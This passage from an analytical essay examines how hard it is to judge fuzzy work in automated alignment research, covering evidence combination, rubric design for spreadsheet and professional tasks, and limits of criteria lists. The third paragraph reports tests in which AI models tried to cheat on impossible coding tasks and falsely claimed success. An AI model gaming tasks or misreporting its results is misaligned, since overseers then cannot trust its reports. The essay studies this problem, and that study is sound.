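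The direct test that Griffin described is too dangerous to run, so the estimate has to rest on someone's judgement of indirect evidence. Researchers can test the new system's honesty in artificial situations, or look for warning signs inside its network, and then judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Physicists misjudge evidence too, but later experiments tend to expose their mistakes. Here, an overly optimistic estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

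Someone also has to combine the evidence. Suppose the odds that the system is safe start at 1:1, and each of ten papers doubles them. If the papers are independent, the final odds are 1,024:1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they are worth no more than one paper, and the final odds are 2:1. Most collections of papers fall somewhere in between, and it is very hard to work out where. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong even if nothing is wrong with any single paper.

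Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to be worse when AI systems do the research. Systems trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes people don't notice, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Some of the systems' arguments may also be too hard for any human to follow. As evidence that current systems already produce misleading work, the paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. These figures are worrying, but they are weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody catches, because the testers could catch the models by knowing the tasks were impossible.

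Splitting a fuzzy task into smaller tasks helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the pieces will be fuzzy too. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Someone then has to combine the answers, which raises the problem of shared assumptions again.

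Leike is more optimistic. In 2026 he replied to a similar argument that even apparently crisp work is full of fuzzy decisions, such as how to structure code and which results to plot. He agreed that such judgement calls are common but thought that most of them arguably don't matter much. He also expects people to keep checking the important results for some time, which would let them notice and correct for errors that the AI systems share. But he conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research, and that researchers hadn't made much progress on it.

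Leike is probably right that most judgement calls are minor, but a few bad ones may do serious harm. Suppose a project involves 1,000 judgement calls, of which only ten matter, and each of those ten has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 40%. Interpreting and combining indirect evidence, the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, plainly involve calls that matter. Leike's reply therefore depends on people recognising the important calls and judging them well, and the central claim of Bowkis and colleagues is that people often judge them badly.

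### Turning a judgement into a list of criteria

A common way to grade a task without an exact criterion is to use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a person or a language model checks the output against. People use rubrics in the hope that several narrow questions are easier to answer reliably than "Is this good?"

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how a rubric can fall short. A user asks for a Total column on a sheet of third-quarter sales and wants the other sheets left unchanged. A reasonable rubric would require that the sheet has a column called Total, each total is the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed.

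Suppose one attempt fills the column with formulas, while another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both meet all three criteria. But if someone later corrects the sales figure for July, the total will update only in the version with formulas, which is surely what the user would want. A third attempt uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and it is unclear from the rubric whether that counts as a change.

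Both problems are easy to miss when reading the rubric but obvious when comparing attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore have AI systems attempt a task. The researchers then look for differences between the attempts that no criterion covers, and add or rewrite criteria to address them.

They tested their rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from three models. For comparison, they had a language model write ordinary rubrics from the task description and the starting workbook alone. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to fill or change matched a reference workbook. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, and the ordinary rubrics passed 42.6%. Their rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted, and the ordinary rubrics failed 2.6%.

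However, this improvement came from better instructions for writing rubrics and from showing the rubric writer how the reference workbook differed from the starting one, not from comparing attempts. These rubrics drew on only one model's attempts, and the first drafts did about as well as the repaired versions. A new task that nobody has solved has no reference workbook to show the rubric writer.

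In a separate experiment, comparing attempts from three families of models led to changes in 20 rubrics that the first process had accepted unchanged. AI reviewers examined 19 of the changes and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so comparing attempts can expose mistakes in an answer key too. But some of the changes made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

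The benchmark's own checker, which compares cells with the reference workbook, makes the opposite kind of error. It rejected all 37 outputs that differed from the reference only in cells the task didn't require changing. One of these tasks was to find typed-in numbers that should be formulas. An output replaced the number 0.053 with a link to another cell containing 0.053, which seems to be what the user asked for. The checker counted this as an error because the reference workbook had left the cell alone. The rubrics by Hasanbeig and colleagues failed only one of the 37.

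### Listing the ways to go wrong

A rubric can list the mistakes that would make an output bad instead of describing a good one. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) does this for 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. Each task has five mandatory yes-or-no criteria, and an output that fails any of them scores zero. Ten further criteria affect the score only if the output passes all five. Maloo wrote down the likely wrong answers to each task before testing any models, and based the mandatory criteria on those answers.

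One example is writing a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has led three colleagues to quit. According to the files, he sued a previous employer for wrongful dismissal, and he alone maintains three critical systems that have hardly any documentation. An ordinary plan would ask him to take part in code reviews and act more professionally. If he later sues, he could argue that his colleagues refused to cooperate, or that "professionally" was a biased standard.

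The mandatory criteria therefore require objectively measurable goals that the employee can meet alone. The plan must also make him document his systems, account for the risk of a lawsuit, and avoid relying on feedback from colleagues. Every leading model that Maloo tested wrote an ordinary plan and scored zero. The same plan might have been fine for another employee, so a grader who saw only the plan couldn't tell whether it was valid.

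The best of the 16 models passed all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, though newer models may do better. Outputs that failed a mandatory criterion still met about half of the other criteria, so a grader who just added up points would have given substantial credit to work that Maloo considers worse than useless.

The mandatory criteria rule out only the mistakes that somebody predicted. A plan could pass all five and still break a local employment law that the rubric doesn't mention. Marklund and colleagues raised the same problem with the agent maintaining an electricity network. Some of the criteria may also be unnecessary. Maloo chose the criteria from drafts by at least three language models, and practitioners reviewed the notes behind them, but an employment lawyer might still accept a plan that used colleagues' feedback alongside strong written evidence.

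### Whether adding criteria makes a rubric exact

The effect of an extra criterion depends on how the rubric combines its criteria. If an output has to meet all of them, as with Maloo's mandatory criteria, a longer list can lead to more false rejections even when every criterion is necessary, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a valid output on each criterion. A valid output then passes a list of five criteria about 90% of the time, but a list of 20 only about 67%.

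If outputs instead earn points for each criterion they meet, lengthening the rubric can let more bad outputs pass. Suppose all criteria carry equal weight and the pass mark is 87.5%. An output with one fatal mistake meets four out of five criteria, so it scores 80% and fails. If the grader adds 15 easier criteria and the output meets them all, it scores 95% and passes.

Something like this may have happened in the spreadsheet tests. The ordinary rubrics were 4.9 times as long as those of Hasanbeig and colleagues and covered more of the corrections the tasks required (57% against 46%), yet they passed more wrong outputs and were no more accurate overall. Length may not be the cause, since 14.0% of the longer rubrics' criteria contradicted the benchmark's expected values, compared with 2.6% for the shorter rubrics.

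Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how well a very long list of criteria can predict which texts people choose. They collected 2.8 million texts, including stories, patents, jokes and mathematical answers, along with records of which ones people had voted for, accepted or given prizes. They then compared the list's predictions with those of a model trained on the texts themselves.

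Spangher and colleagues used criteria, such as whether a story could be read aloud without stumbling, to predict which stories on a Reddit writing forum were more popular. With eight criteria, the predictions ranked a more popular story above a less popular one 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 144 criteria, the figure was 66.5%. A model trained on the texts reached 79%, or about 73% after they corrected for clues unrelated to quality. The extra 136 criteria therefore closed about a third to a half of the gap, and the researchers estimate that accuracy would level off at 66.8% however many more they found.

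The gap was smaller in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, where lists of criteria captured at least 85% of what was predictable about people's choices. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. When two people read texts that scored highly with the trained model but not on the criteria, they often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to define them more precisely.

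These figures measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is valid. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic checks of correctness were almost useless for predicting which answers were accepted, perhaps because people also want an answer they can follow. A list of criteria could predict popularity badly and still identify correct proofs well. For stories written to please readers, preference is much closer to the writer's goal, so the remaining gap is harder to dismiss.

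A rubric gets closer to exact when someone finds a requirement that the people concerned would accept as soon as they saw it. Almost all users who compared the two spreadsheets would agree that the totals should update. Adding criteria wouldn't settle who should win the short-story prize, because the judges would still weight them differently, as the supporters do in Gallie's game.
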